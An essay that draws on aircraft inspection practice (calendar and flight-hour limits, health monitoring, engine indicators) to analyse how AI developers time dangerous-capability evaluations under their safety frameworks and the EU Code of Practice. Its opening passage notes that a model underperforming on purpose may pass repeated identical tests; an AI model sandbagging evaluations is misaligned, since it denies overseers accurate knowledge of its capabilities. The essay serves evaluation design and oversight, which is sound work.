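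Testing more often doesn't help here unless the tests change. Bova and colleagues assume that a test which misses something once will miss it every time, so evaluators learn only from tests for dangers that AI has newly reached. This is an extreme form of the sealant problem. Results from real tests vary somewhat from run to run, so repeating them has some value. But if a developer's prompts can't bring out a capability in March, the same prompts probably won't in April, and a model that underperforms on purpose may do so both times. A developer should count two tests as separate checks only if it changes something between them, such as the team, the tools or the fine-tuning.

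The numbers are illustrative, and the delays are measured in steps of AI progress, each of which could take a month or a year. Bova and colleagues say that their assumptions are unlikely to hold in practice. Real tests raise false alarms, and real dangers don't all fit on one scale. They also considered published tests by METR and by Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, and found it hard to work out the detection rates. A developer can use Bova and colleagues' results to decide where to add tests, but not to choose between a two-month and a four-month interval.

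### Is capability growth regular enough?

Nowlan and Heap's condition that the warning time be reasonably consistent is the hardest for AI to meet. METR (January 2026) gives three doubling times for the same series of models, depending on the year in which the measurement starts. With a buffer of two doublings, 122 days for testing and safeguards, and one look, they lead to very different schedules:

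| Start of the measurement | Doubling time | Longest interval |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | About 196 days | 270 days |
| 2023 | 131 days | 140 days |
| 2024 | 89 days | 56 days |

The most recent rate, which seems the natural one to use, is based on the fewest models. It is also probably a little too fast, because METR's March 2026 correction lowered its values for recent models by up to 20%. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR (May 2026) also says that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, and the strongest models have already reached that point.

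*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) bases Google DeepMind's plans on "approximate continuity", the expectation that general capabilities will not make large, sudden jumps as long as inputs such as compute and research effort grow fairly gradually. The plans do not rely on a steady rate of progress over calendar time, because Google DeepMind finds it plausible that AI systems will take over much of AI research and speed it up.

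This is an argument for measuring the buffer in compute rather than months. If capability grows smoothly with compute, a developer can allow a set increase in compute between tests, however quickly that increase happens. A limit in months is safe only if developers also keep adding compute and improving methods at the same pace. Suppose the first doubling takes four months, as expected, but the second takes three. The two-doubling buffer then lasts seven months instead of eight, and the interval between tests falls from four months to three. The developer would probably discover this only after setting the schedule.

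Better methods can also raise capability without more compute, as they did with GPT-5, so tracking compute alone is not enough. The assumption of approximate continuity allows for this by including research effort as an input, but nobody has a good way to measure that effort. The assumption also covers general capabilities, and a specific danger may grow less smoothly. Bova and colleagues point out that danger could follow an S-shaped curve as general capabilities improve, rising slowly, then fast, then slowly again. This might happen if an attack needs several skills and a model is useless for the attack until it has all of them.

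Shah and colleagues want developers to prepare safeguards based on forecasts of when a model will reach a dangerous level. Those forecasts may not be good enough yet. Anthropic admitted in 2024 that it could not make confident predictions about safety buffers. With a four-month doubling time and four months of preparation, a developer that doesn't know whether its buffer is one doubling or three could get an interval of anywhere from zero to eight months from the formula.

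Crack growth isn't perfectly regular either. *Determination of inspection interval for aircraft structures using Stochastic Approaches* criticises the traditional method of setting intervals because it can't account for variation in crack growth, and uses probabilities instead. But aircraft engineers have an advantage that AI developers mostly lack. They put a full-size airframe, or a large part of one, through simulated flights on the ground, keeping it well ahead of the aircraft in service. Until the manufacturer has finished this test, the FAA doesn't allow any aircraft of that type to make more than half as many flights as the test airframe has been through.

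The developer of the most capable model has nothing comparable, because no other model is further along. A developer that is a year behind can look at what its rivals' models proved able to do, although its own model may develop differently.

Engineers also allow for uncertainty by dividing their time estimates by a safety factor. For cracks that appear in many places at once, the FAA suggests that airlines modify or replace the structure after half the average time the problem takes to develop if inspections are effective, or a third of that time if they aren't. These factors are meant for scheduling modification or replacement rather than inspections, so they apply only loosely here. Still, halving the eight-month buffer in the example leaves four months, all of which the developer needs for testing and safeguards, so even the milder of the FAA's two margins would leave no time for an interval.

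Aircraft engineers sometimes face the same problem when a crack grows too fast for practical inspections. The FAA then advises manufacturers to consider a method that finds smaller cracks, and to replace or modify the part if inspection still can't be made safe and effective. For an AI developer, finding smaller cracks would mean setting the alert at a lower level of capability. With a four-month doubling time, one more doubling in the buffer adds four months to the interval. The lower alert level would also cause more false alarms, and so more full assessments of models that turn out to be harmless.

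A developer could do the equivalent of replacing the part by putting safeguards in place without waiting for a test to show that the model needs them. Noticing the capability in time would then matter less. The developer would still have to check that the safeguards work, and it could schedule those checks based on how often the safeguards fail, as airlines do for emergency equipment.

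## Combining limits so that whichever comes first decides

In Revision 25, Airbus replaced the A320 door task's limit of 8,000 flight hours with one of 12,000 flight hours or 36 months, whichever comes first. An aircraft that flies 4,000 hours a year could previously go two years between inspections, and one that flies 1,000 hours a year could go eight. Both can now go three years. Without the 36-month limit, the second aircraft could go twelve. The change relaxed the schedule for aircraft that fly more than about 2,700 hours a year and tightened it for those that fly less, because at that rate an aircraft takes 36 months to fly 8,000 hours.

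With only a limit in flight hours, an airline could leave a rarely flown aircraft to corrode for years without an inspection. If the limit were only in months, an airline that flew almost around the clock could wear out a part well before its inspection. Setting both limits lets the manufacturer write a single report for all airlines without knowing how much each will fly.

Some checks have three limits. Aircraft Commerce gives the basic interval for a light check on the A320 as 750 flight hours, 750 flights or four months. An aircraft whose flights average less than an hour reaches the flight limit before the hour limit. If its flights averaged 24 minutes, as Aloha's did, it would reach 750 flights after about 300 hours.

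Not every task needs more than one limit. Aviation Business News reports that Revision 13 of the A330's maintenance report dropped the common intervals for C-check tasks and gave each task an interval in whichever unit suited it best, or in a combination of units.

### The annual and 100-hour inspections

*§ 91.409 Inspections*, a federal rule published online in the eCFR, prohibits flying most light aircraft in the United States unless they have had an annual inspection within the preceding 12 calendar months. An aircraft that carries paying passengers or is provided for paid flying lessons also needs an inspection every 100 hours.

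An aircraft that a flying school flies 600 hours a year reaches the 100-hour limit, and needs an inspection, every two months. A private owner's aircraft that flies 50 hours a year reaches the annual limit first, so it needs one inspection a year. Under the 100-hour rule alone, it would go two years without an inspection.

An annual inspection also counts as a 100-hour inspection, so the school needs six inspections a year instead of seven. But a 100-hour inspection counts as an annual one only if the inspector is authorized to do annual inspections and records it as one. AI developers could use a similar rule, in which a full assessment restarts both the compute count and the calendar, while a quick automated check restarts neither.

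The owner may exceed the 100-hour limit by up to 10 hours while flying to a place where the inspection can be done, but the extra time counts toward the next 100 hours. If mechanics inspect the aircraft at 107 hours, the next inspection is due 93 hours later.

Owners of larger aircraft who switch from one inspection programme to another must carry over the hours, months and cycles that the aircraft has accumulated. Otherwise an owner could put off an inspection by changing programmes shortly before it was due. The same precaution would make sense for AI developers, who rewrite their safety frameworks quite often. A developer that has used up most of its compute allowance under an old rule shouldn't start again from zero under the new one.

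### Which limit comes first

Suppose a task is due every 6,000 flight hours or 24 months, whichever comes first. To find the due date, a planner divides 6,000 by the aircraft's monthly flight hours and uses the result or 24 months, whichever is shorter.

| Hours flown per year | Time to reach 6,000 hours | Inspection due | Hours flown by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 72 months | 24 months | 2,000 |
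| 3,000 | 24 months | 24 months | 6,000 |
| 4,000 | 18 months | 18 months | 6,000 |

An aircraft that flies more than 3,000 hours a year reaches the hour limit first, and one that flies less reaches the calendar limit first.

In practice, the calendar limit often comes first. Aircraft Commerce reports that at typical rates of use, the Boeing 767 reaches its calendar limits before its hour and flight limits for most groups of tasks. The Airbus A380's base check has limits of 24 months and 12,000 flight hours. An aircraft would reach both at the same time if it flew 6,000 hours a year, or more than 16 hours a day, so the hour limit mainly matters for airlines that fly their aircraft for unusually long hours.

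To lengthen an interval, a manufacturer generally has to raise both limits. Aircraft Commerce reports that moving the A380's checks from 24 to 36 months also required raising the hour limit from 12,000 to 18,000. Otherwise an aircraft flying 5,000 hours a year would have reached 12,000 hours after 29 months and lost more than half of the extra year.

Planners also have to recalculate when an airline changes how much it flies. If an aircraft flies 1,000 hours in its first year, the task in the table looks certain to fall due at 24 months. But if it then flies 6,000 hours a year, it will reach the hour limit at month 22. A rule with two limits sets the right date only if somebody keeps both counts up to date. This matters more in AI, where the pace can change a lot within a single interval.

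### The developers' rules

Three developers, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind, have published rules of this kind. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2023) called for evaluations whenever effective compute more than doubled or a major algorithmic breakthrough occurred, but it had no calendar limit. In its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2024), Google DeepMind aimed to evaluate its models at every sixfold increase in effective compute and after every three months of fine-tuning progress.

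In 2023, Anthropic committed to reassessing its models after a fourfold increase in effective compute or three months, whichever came first. In October 2024 it extended the three months to six, partly, it said, to avoid rushed testing. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) kept that rule. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, instead requires the company to publish a Risk Report every three to six months, analyzing the dangers of its models and the safeguards on them.

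| Developer and date | When an assessment was due | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, December 2023 | Effective compute more than doubles | The April 2025 revision has no multiple and relies on releases and significant changes |
| Google DeepMind, May 2024 | Sixfold effective compute, and every three months of fine-tuning progress | The February 2025 revision promises regular evaluation without either number |
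| Anthropic, September 2023 | Fourfold effective compute or three months | Anthropic lengthened three months to six in October 2024 |
| Anthropic, October 2024 | Fourfold effective compute or six months' worth of fine-tuning and similar work | Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | A Risk Report every three to six months, with extra analyses of some models | In force since 8 July 2026 |

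All three companies had dropped their compute multiples by the end of February 2026. The old rules are still worth studying because they are the most specific attempts so far to combine compute and time.

### What Anthropic's six months stood for

Under the 2024 rule, Anthropic first ran a preliminary assessment to decide whether a model was "notably more capable" than the last one to go through comprehensive testing. A model qualified if it reached either limit, and comprehensive testing then had to follow, ideally finishing within about a month. The company's Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, could also order the testing if a model had reached neither limit.

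The fourfold limit mostly covered pre-training. Anthropic counted a new pretrained model as a fourfold rise in effective compute if it improved on relevant tests as much as the old one would have with four times the training compute. The company planned to track this during pre-training, on material such as coding and science.

One limit left out fine-tuning, better prompts and the software tools that let a model act as an agent. Anthropic covered these with the other limit, which a model reached when six months' worth of such work had accumulated. Anthropic measured the work in calendar time because it had no metric for its effect.

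An aircraft's calendar limit usually guards against something that depends on time, such as corrosion. Anthropic's calendar limit partly stood in for progress in fine-tuning methods, which it had no direct way to measure. An airline that couldn't read its aircraft's flight hours would be in a similar position. It might assume that each aircraft flies 3,000 hours a year and inspect every 24 months to stay within 6,000 hours. If each aircraft actually flew 4,500 hours a year, it would have flown 9,000 by the inspection. Similarly, if fine-tuning methods start to improve twice as fast, six months will bring as much progress as a year used to.

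The reasoning methods of late 2024 show how uneven this progress can be. Epoch AI estimates that they gave a tenfold saving in pre-training, considerably more than the fourfold rise that made testing due. Under the six-month limit, the same advance would have counted only as a few weeks of elapsed time.

The calendar limit had to allow for both the developer's own fine-tuning and outsiders' progress. A developer can roughly measure its own fine-tuning by the compute it spends or the gain on a fixed set of tests. If it counted that work separately, it could base the calendar limit on how fast outsiders' methods improve.

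When a model was only just below a dangerous threshold, the Responsible Scaling Officer could allow less than a fourfold rise before better safeguards were in place, but the policy provided no matching cut to the six months. Extending only one of an A380's limits would have wasted much of the extension, whereas tightening only one limit here could have weakened a precaution, because the extra danger might just as easily have come from fine-tuning.

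### Converting compute into months

A developer can work out which limit it will reach first by converting the compute limit into time:

months = 12 × ln(multiple) / ln(growth per year)

In a footnote to its current policy, Anthropic gives an example in which training compute and algorithmic efficiency each grow threefold in a year, so effective compute grows ninefold. It then considers doubling that rate of progress, which would require the company to fit two years of ninefold growth, an 81-fold increase, into one year.

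At ninefold annual growth, effective compute takes 7.6 months to rise fourfold, so Anthropic's six-month limit would have come first. At 81-fold growth, it takes 3.8 months, so the compute limit would have come first. The limits coincide at 16-fold growth, because effective compute then rises fourfold every six months. The same calculation for the other rules gives the following results, although each company may measure effective compute differently.

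| Rule | Compute limit at 9-fold growth | Compute limit at 81-fold growth | Calendar limit | Growth at which the limits coincide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2023 | 3.8 months | 1.9 months | None | None |
| Anthropic, 2023 | 7.6 months | 3.8 months | 3 months | 256-fold |
| Google DeepMind, 2024 | 9.8 months | 4.9 months | 3 months | 1,296-fold |
| Anthropic, 2024 | 7.6 months | 3.8 months | 6 months | 16-fold |

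If Google DeepMind had kept to its three-month interval, its compute limit would hardly ever have been reached first, and neither would Anthropic's original one. Anthropic lengthened its interval from three months to six, so its compute limit could be reached first at growth rates that might actually occur.

AI may already be dramatically speeding up AI research. Anthropic's policy treats a doubled rate of progress as one sign of this, if AI is plausibly responsible for much of the doubling. Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) quotes a filing of 10 November 2026 in which Anthropic said it had met this threshold. The company based the decision on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, rather than on observations of current ones. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) had already called it plausible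 that the company's mid-July models had crossed its early warning threshold.

METR also found that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, according to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. The uncertainty range was 1.3 to 3 times. If the earlier rate was ninefold growth, the fourfold compute limit would be reached after 5.8 months at the low end of that range and 2.5 months at the high end. The compute limit would come first in both cases, but by less than a week at the low end.

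These figures can't show which limit would come first, because the ninefold rate is only Anthropic's illustration and METR measured progress with a capability index rather than effective compute. But a developer with both limits wouldn't need to know in advance. It would test after six months, or earlier if progress was fast.

Anthropic's current policy no longer includes the fourfold limit on growth in effective compute between Risk Reports. When effective compute grows ninefold a year, it triples in six months. If progress has doubled in speed, annual growth is 81-fold, and effective compute could grow ninefold in the six months between reports, more than twice what the old limit allowed.

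The gap can be slightly longer, because a report only has to cover models and activities up to a date no more than 30 days before publication. A change just after that date may not be covered until the next report, about seven months later. At 81-fold annual growth, effective compute would rise 13-fold in that time.

Anthropic must publish a separate analysis in some cases, such as when it releases a significantly more capable model. It also has 30 days to publish one after deciding that a model in internal use could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research. These requirements may well bring most of the important assessments forward. But Anthropic judges what counts as significant, whereas anybody with the company's figures could have checked whether effective compute had risen fourfold.

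### Just short of both limits

A rule that requires reassessment when either limit is reached can miss a model that is close to both. Suppose that six months of fine-tuning improves a model as much as a fourfold rise in effective compute, and that the two gains multiply. Anthropic never claimed this, but it is a natural way to compare the limits. A model with 3.9 times the effective compute and five and a half months of fine-tuning would have reached neither limit, yet its combined improvement would equal about a 14-fold rise in effective compute.

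Aircraft engineers mostly avoid this problem because wear and corrosion often affect different parts, or the same part in different ways. The Aloha accident was an exception, because corrosion made each flight more damaging. In AI, pre-training and fine-tuning nearly always act together, since both improve the same model and an attacker benefits from the combined improvement.

A developer could instead add up the share of each limit that it has used. A fourfold rise in effective compute is two doublings, so a model whose effective compute had doubled once in three months would have used half of that limit and half of the six-month limit, and would be due for assessment. Engineers do something similar for metal fatigue, adding up the share of a part's life that loads of different sizes use. If effective compute grew ninefold a year, a full assessment would be due every 3.3 months instead of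 every six. With 81-fold growth, it would be due every 2.3 months instead of every 3.8.

This is an inference from the arithmetic, and no developer in the table has adopted it. It would also require more frequent full assessments. To reduce the work, a developer could run only the automated tests when the shares add up to one, and do the full assessment when either limit runs out or the tests show an unexpected gain.

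### The EU Code of Practice

The European Union's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) combines several kinds of limit. Companies sign it voluntarily to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, and its safety chapter covers the most advanced models. Three of its measures affect the timing of assessments.

Measure 1.2 covers lighter evaluations, such as automated tests, that signatories run throughout a model's life. Each signatory chooses its own trigger points for them, in units such as time, training compute, inference compute, stages of development or the number of people with access. The results can lead the signatory to investigate further or to repeat its full risk assessment.

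Measure 1.3 covers the company's safety framework rather than any one model, much as an airline reviews its maintenance programme as well as its aircraft. A signatory must review the framework every 12 months after putting the model on the market, or when it has reasonable grounds to believe that the framework or the company's adherence to it is no longer adequate, whichever comes sooner. If capability doubles every four months, models could improve eightfold in a year, so a company should probably not rely on the annual review to notice that its trigger points are too far apart.

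Under Measure 7.6, a signatory must give the EU's AI Office an updated report on each of its most capable models at least every six months, and sooner after certain events. It can skip the six-month update in three situations:

- The model's capabilities, tendencies and access to tools haven't changed since the last report.
- The company will put a more capable model on the market within a month.
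- The model counts as similarly safe or safer than a suitable reference model for every risk the company has identified.

A calendar limit is useful because outsiders' methods improve even when the model stays the same, so exempting unchanged models defeats much of its purpose. The Code still requires an update when new developments undermine the old assessment, but someone has to notice them first. A US aircraft owner can also skip the annual inspection while an aircraft is parked, but must have it done before flying again, whereas millions of people may be using an exempt AI model the whole time.

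The exemption for an upcoming model is easier to justify, because the virologists and security experts who would reassess the old model are probably busy with the new one. But the old model may stay on sale, and once it is no longer among the company's most capable, it also falls outside the six-month rule.

The Code lets companies set their own trigger points. Signatories have to describe and justify them in the framework they give the AI Office, but they need to publish only a summary, and only where that is necessary to assess or reduce the risks. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have signed. Of the revised frameworks in the table of developers' rules, only Anthropic's gives a numerical interval, and it applies to Risk Reports rather than lighter evaluations. Anthropic also says it will use separate documents where legal requirements go beyond its policy. Outsiders can't tell from these frameworks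 how much time or compute any of the three companies allows between lighter evaluations.

### The price of inspecting early

Whenever one limit decides, part of the other goes unused. An aircraft that flies 1,000 hours a year reaches a two-year calendar limit after using only a third of its 6,000 hours. Over 12 years, mechanics do the task six times instead of the two that the hour limit alone would require. The four extra inspections are redundant only if corrosion isn't a real danger to that part, in which case the manufacturer should remove the calendar limit.

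How many assessments a time limit adds for an AI developer depends on how far apart the limits are. With ninefold growth, Anthropic would have done a full assessment every 7.6 months under the compute limit alone. The six-month limit added about two assessments every five years, which seems like little extra work for catching improvements in fine-tuning. Google DeepMind's 2024 rule would have required four evaluations a year, compared with little more than one under its compute limit alone.

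A shorter interval doesn't necessarily make a developer safer, because more frequent assessments leave less time for developing better tests. If each full assessment takes a month, a team spends a sixth of its time on assessments with a six-month interval and a third with a three-month interval. Anthropic had this problem with its original rule.

A developer can reduce the waste by basing the team's work on whichever limit comes first. If effective compute has risen fourfold, the model is different, and the team can learn something new even from the old tests. If six months have passed and the model hasn't changed, the team should focus on the tools and prompts that outsiders have developed since the last assessment, and could reasonably skip much of the rest.

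US owners can apply for a progressive inspection, in which mechanics inspect an aircraft in stages, as long as they cover all of it every 12 months. A developer might similarly spread out its tests, checking for biological risks in one month and cyber risks two months later, so that its specialists aren't all busy at once. The US rule doesn't count a routine inspection plus a detailed look at several components as a complete inspection. AI developers would need to be at least as strict, because a model can change between stages, in which case no single version would have been through every test.

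## Letting a monitored indicator decide when to inspect

A limit in hours, months or compute is an indirect way of judging condition. Engineers assume that after a certain amount of use or time, a part has probably deteriorated enough to need attention. If they can measure the deterioration directly, they may not need that assumption.

Airlines once relied heavily on taking apart and rebuilding engines and other complicated equipment at a fixed age, whatever their condition. They gave up many of these age limits after studying how equipment failed.

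### Why airlines gave up fixed overhaul limits

While rapidly extending the time between overhauls, United Airlines checked whether its equipment was becoming less reliable. For many components, its engineers calculated the chance that an item of a given age would fail in the next stretch of flying. Nowlan and Heap illustrate the calculation with three months of 1974 data on a Boeing 737 engine. About 69.2% of the engines lasted 1,000 hours after a shop visit, and 63.9% lasted 1,200. So 5.3% of all the engines failed between those ages, which is 7.7% of those still running at 1,000 hours.

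The results for all the components fell into six patterns, three of which level off:

| Chance of failure as the item ages | Share of items |
|---|---|
| High at first, then low, then rises sharply | 4% |
| Steady or slowly rising, then rises sharply | 2% |
| Rises gradually, with no sharp increase | 5% |
| Levels off, after a low start, after a high start or from the beginning | 89% |

Only 6% of items had an age at which failures clearly became more common. For 89%, an old unit was about as likely to fail in the next hundred hours as a middle-aged one, so rebuilding it at a set age did not make it more reliable.

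Nowlan and Heap attribute this to the many ways a complicated machine can fail. Each type of failure has its own typical age, so the failures are spread over the machine's whole life. Of 50 newly installed engines of the same 737 type, 29 ran for more than 2,000 hours. The other 21 failed at an average of 861 hours, but the failures didn't cluster around that average. Rebuilding a machine can also introduce new faults, so a scheduled overhaul may make a reliable machine less reliable for a while.

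Turbine engines do become gradually more likely to fail with age, but even for them an age limit can be a poor bargain. Nowlan and Heap's figures for the 737 engine give the following results per million flight hours:

| Rule | Failures | Scheduled overhauls | Total shop visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| No age limit | 552 | 0 | 552 |
| Overhaul at 2,000 hours | 416 | 302 | 718 |

The limit prevents 136 failures but requires the airline to do 302 scheduled overhauls. It saves on workshop costs only if a scheduled overhaul costs less than 45% as much as repairing a failed engine. The case for a limit is stronger if failures also delay flights.

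The 89% is a share of item types and doesn't reflect how dangerous their failures are. The items that do wear out include tyres, brake pads, compressor blades and the whole structure of the aircraft, so a fuselage like Aloha's is among them. The curves also cover only the ages that United let its equipment reach. If United always sent a component to the workshop at 3,000 hours, nobody could have seen that it would wear out at 5,000.

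### What "condition" means

In on-condition maintenance, mechanics still inspect items at fixed intervals, even without overhaul limits. In one of Nowlan and Heap's examples, mechanics measure a pin that shows how far a brake lining has worn, and normally replace the brake if the pin is shorter than a quarter of an inch.

Condition monitoring, as airlines used the term in the 1970s, involved no preventive work. The airline let an item run until it failed, which was acceptable only if the failure posed no direct danger. It watched the failure rate across its fleet and, despite the name, did not have to monitor the condition of any particular item. If the rate rose from two failures per 10,000 hours to five, engineers would look for a cause.

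The modern method is health monitoring, in which sensors measure an item's condition during flight. The aircraft sends the data to the ground, where software compares it with an alert level. The FAA's *Operational Authorization of Integrated Aircraft Health Management Systems* (2022) gives tyre pressure as an example.

An AI developer could do the equivalent of any of these. A monthly automated test resembles on-condition maintenance, while tracking scores throughout training is closer to health monitoring. Running no tests and waiting for reports of harm would be condition monitoring in the old sense, which would be reckless for a capability that could help somebody make a biological weapon.

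### Reading an engine

Exhaust gas temperature is a good example of a monitored indicator. As an engine wears, it burns more fuel to produce the same thrust, and its exhaust gets hotter. Engineers track the margin between the exhaust temperature at full take-off power and the highest temperature allowed. They first correct each reading for the weather and the power setting, because otherwise a hot day could look like wear.

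Suppose a new engine has a margin of 60°C and loses 4°C every 1,000 flights. If the airline removes engines when the margin falls to 10°C, this one should last about 12,500 flights. After 5,000 flights the margin is 40°C, as expected, but over the next few days it drops to 28°C. That is still well above the removal level, but the engine has lost as much margin in days as it should have lost in 3,000 flights. Engineers would check that the sensor was working and then look inside the engine. They need one alert for a low margin and another for a sudden drop, because the first alone would not have caught this change.

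They also have to decide how many readings to wait for. If each reading is typically off by about 5°C and the errors are independent, the average of ten is off by only about 1.6°C. But an aircraft that makes five flights a day takes two days to produce ten readings, so waiting for a more reliable average delays the warning.

A much cruder indicator can work if it only prompts a better inspection. On one Boeing 747 engine, 24 bolts held an air seal in place, and broken bolts rattled inside the seal. Under the airline's instructions, which Nowlan and Heap reproduce, mechanics turn the fan very slowly, listen at the back of the engine and estimate the number of broken bolts from the rattles. The engine can stay in service if they estimate three or fewer, but if they estimate four or more, they have to look inside with a borescope within 75 hours.

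The count is good enough to decide when to look more closely, though a rattle is not enough evidence to pass an engine as safe. The count triggers a borescope inspection while 20 of the 24 bolts are still intact. The mechanics also report each count with the engine's hours since its last shop visit, so engineers can see how quickly bolts are breaking across the fleet.

### What regulators ask of a sensor

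Using a sensor to prompt an extra inspection is fairly uncontroversial. Under the FAA guidance, airlines don't need authorization for extra tasks that have no bearing on whether the aircraft is fit to fly. They do need it to judge fitness to fly from sensor data alone, or to change the maintenance schedule based on that data. The monitoring system must be "certified for credit", which means its approved design allows it to replace or alter normal maintenance.

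The manufacturer sets the alert levels during certification. An airline may choose a stricter level, for example by removing a brake with 5% of its wear remaining instead of the manufacturer's 2%. To relax a level, the airline has to use the FAA's process for extending maintenance intervals.

The FAA also expects airlines to plan for the system's failures. They should notice missing data as early as possible and may have to send a mechanic to do the original task by hand. Airlines that aren't required to have a formal system for analysing their maintenance should tell the manufacturer and the FAA about faults that the sensors missed and alerts that workshop testing didn't confirm. Sensor data can never substitute for a "required inspection item", a job that a second person has to check because a mistake could endanger the aircraft.

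Regulators and manufacturers are even stricter about sensors in the MSG-3 analysis, whose rules they agree on through the International Maintenance Review Board Policy Board. The board's *Amendment to IP180 to clarify system features to be certified* (2021) limits health monitoring to tasks that don't concern safety, which has made the method of little use for helicopters. Minutes published by EASA record that a helicopter industry group wasn't interested in it, mainly because most of the parts monitored on helicopters fall into categories 5 and 8, the two safety categories.

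Progress has been slow even for tasks that don't affect safety. In EASA's list, the paper on engine trend monitoring dates from 1997, but the one that brought health monitoring into MSG-3 didn't come until 2018. SAE International's *Utilizing Integrated Vehicle Health Management Systems for Airworthiness Credit*, an industry standard, describes a process for getting such a system approved but leaves the applicant and the regulator to settle how much evidence is enough.

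An assessment of whether an AI model could help build a weapon is clearly a safety task. By the standard aviation applies in MSG-3, a developer couldn't replace that assessment with a benchmark score, however well the benchmark had performed.

### Questions for a capability indicator

Nowlan and Heap's conditions for an on-condition inspection can be turned into three questions about an AI capability indicator. No developer or regulator has adopted them in this form.

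The developer should first ask whether the indicator changes before the model becomes dangerous. Scores on a virology troubleshooting test might rise beforehand, if novices can't make a weapon without that skill. Scores on a general reasoning test might rise at the same time as the danger, or long before it. The best evidence would come from past models. If those that scored higher on the indicator also scored higher in later full assessments, the developer has some reason to trust the indicator.

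It should then ask whether the test can detect the change. If two equally capable models each answer a different set of 200 questions and get about half right, their scores will typically differ by around five percentage points by chance. An alert set for a three-point rise would often go off when capability hasn't changed, while one set for a 20-point rise could miss a real improvement. Using the same questions each time reduces the noise, but the developer then has to keep them out of the training data.

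Finally, it should check whether the safety buffer leaves enough time to act after an alert. An indicator that rises only once the model is dangerous can help limit the damage but can't serve as a warning.

### Google DeepMind's alert thresholds

Google DeepMind bases its approach on this kind of indicator. Its *Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0*, published in February 2025, defines critical capability levels, at which a model could cause severe harm without extra safeguards. It calls for regular "early warning evaluations" with an "alert threshold" to flag such a level. The company also intended to evaluate any of its most powerful models that might be exceptionally better than earlier ones.

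In September 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) described these tests as the core of a broader assessment that also includes systematically identifying risks and explicitly deciding whether they are acceptable. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) quotes that month's version of the company's framework, which allows the company to test more often, or move the alert threshold, if progress is so fast that the safety buffer may no longer be adequate.

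Testing more often can't always replace setting an earlier alert. Suppose the company tests every three months, needs four months to finish its assessment and prepare safeguards, and expects capability to double every four months. The alert should then go off seven months, or 1.75 doublings, before a model reaches the dangerous level, when it is about 30% of the way there. If capability starts doubling every two months, a model would go from that alert to the dangerous level in three and a half months. The company needs four months to prepare, so even daily testing would leave too little time. If it kept testing every three months, it would have to lower the alert to about 9% of the dangerous level or prepare its safeguards sooner.

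To detect the danger that AI will speed up AI research, Google DeepMind may base the alert on its own rate of progress rather than a test score. This measures the danger more directly than a benchmark of programming tasks would. But the first critical level is reached only after a substantial speed-up has already happened. To get any warning before then, the company would have to set the alert at a small speed-up, which is hard to distinguish from a few unusually productive months of research.

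Outsiders have little way to check whether an alert should have gone off. Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI scored 12 companies' frameworks against 65 criteria. Google DeepMind scored 10% on defining its dangerous levels in numbers, because it used phrases such as "sufficient uplift" without stating how to measure them. In April 2026 Google DeepMind added "tracked capability levels" in some areas. The commentary *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* welcomed them but found that the framework still relied on internal judgement, with limited accountability to outsiders.

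### Should the schedule depend on noticing a jump?

Stelling and colleagues object to schedules that depend on a developer noticing a jump in capability. The developer may need a full assessment to notice the jump, so if it waits for a jump before assessing, it could wait indefinitely.

They therefore reward fixed intervals. Anthropic's policy at the time, which set limits on both compute and time, got 100% for evaluation frequency. Naver, a South Korean internet company, got 90% for promising to test every three months or whenever performance rose sixfold. Seven of the 12 companies got 10% or less. A fixed interval also makes it easier for outsiders to tell when a company has missed an evaluation.

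The indicator and the full assessment can have separate schedules. An airline takes engine temperature readings routinely, whether or not an engine seems hot, and uses them to decide whether a mechanic should look inside. Similarly, a developer could run a quick test every week, whatever it expects to find, and use the result only to decide whether to do a full assessment.

This answers the objection to irregular testing, but the weekly test may still miss some jumps. Suppose that jumps happen at random times, that the weekly test detects 80% of them on its first run after the jump and never detects the rest, and that a full assessment detects them all.

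| Rule | Average time before the developer finds a jump |
|---|---|
| Full assessment every six months | Three months |
| Weekly test only | A few days for 80% of jumps, never for the other 20% |
| Weekly test, plus a full assessment every six months | About three weeks |

The combination works well even with a mediocre indicator. If the weekly test detected only half the jumps, the average delay would be about seven weeks, still much shorter than three months. But the developer gets this benefit only if it keeps the six-month assessment, so Stelling and colleagues are right that the indicator shouldn't be able to cancel it.

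### Recent indicators

Three cases from 2026 show how hard it is to find a dependable indicator. The first is ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, all of which people can solve. When the ARC Prize Foundation released the test in March, the best score by a leading AI model was 0.5%. By 24 July, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had reached 30.2%, according to the foundation's *Claude Opus 5* (July 2026). On 3 September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% under the same standard conditions, the foundation reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026).

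Scores on the test rose as models improved, but too quickly to leave much time to act. The best score rose by more than 30 points in 41 days, so a developer that ran the test every three months could have missed most of the rise through the middle of the scale. The two models come from different companies, and a single developer testing snapshots of its own model might have seen a smoother rise. Still, a score near zero did not mean that a high score was far off. No one has shown that skill at these puzzles comes before any particular dangerous ability.

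The reading also depends on the software around the model. On the same day, Astra scored 99.9% with software that used OpenAI's own features for managing what stays in the model's context. A developer has to keep this software the same from test to test to follow a trend. It should also run a separate test with the best software available to find out how dangerous the model might be, because an attacker could use that software too.

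METR's time horizon had a different problem, because the models became too capable for its tasks to measure reliably. METR measured Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, at about 12 hours and doesn't consider its current tasks reliable above 16 hours. If the time horizon doubles every four months, it goes from 12 hours to 16 in less than two months. A developer using this indicator could have seen in February that the indicator would soon need to be replaced.

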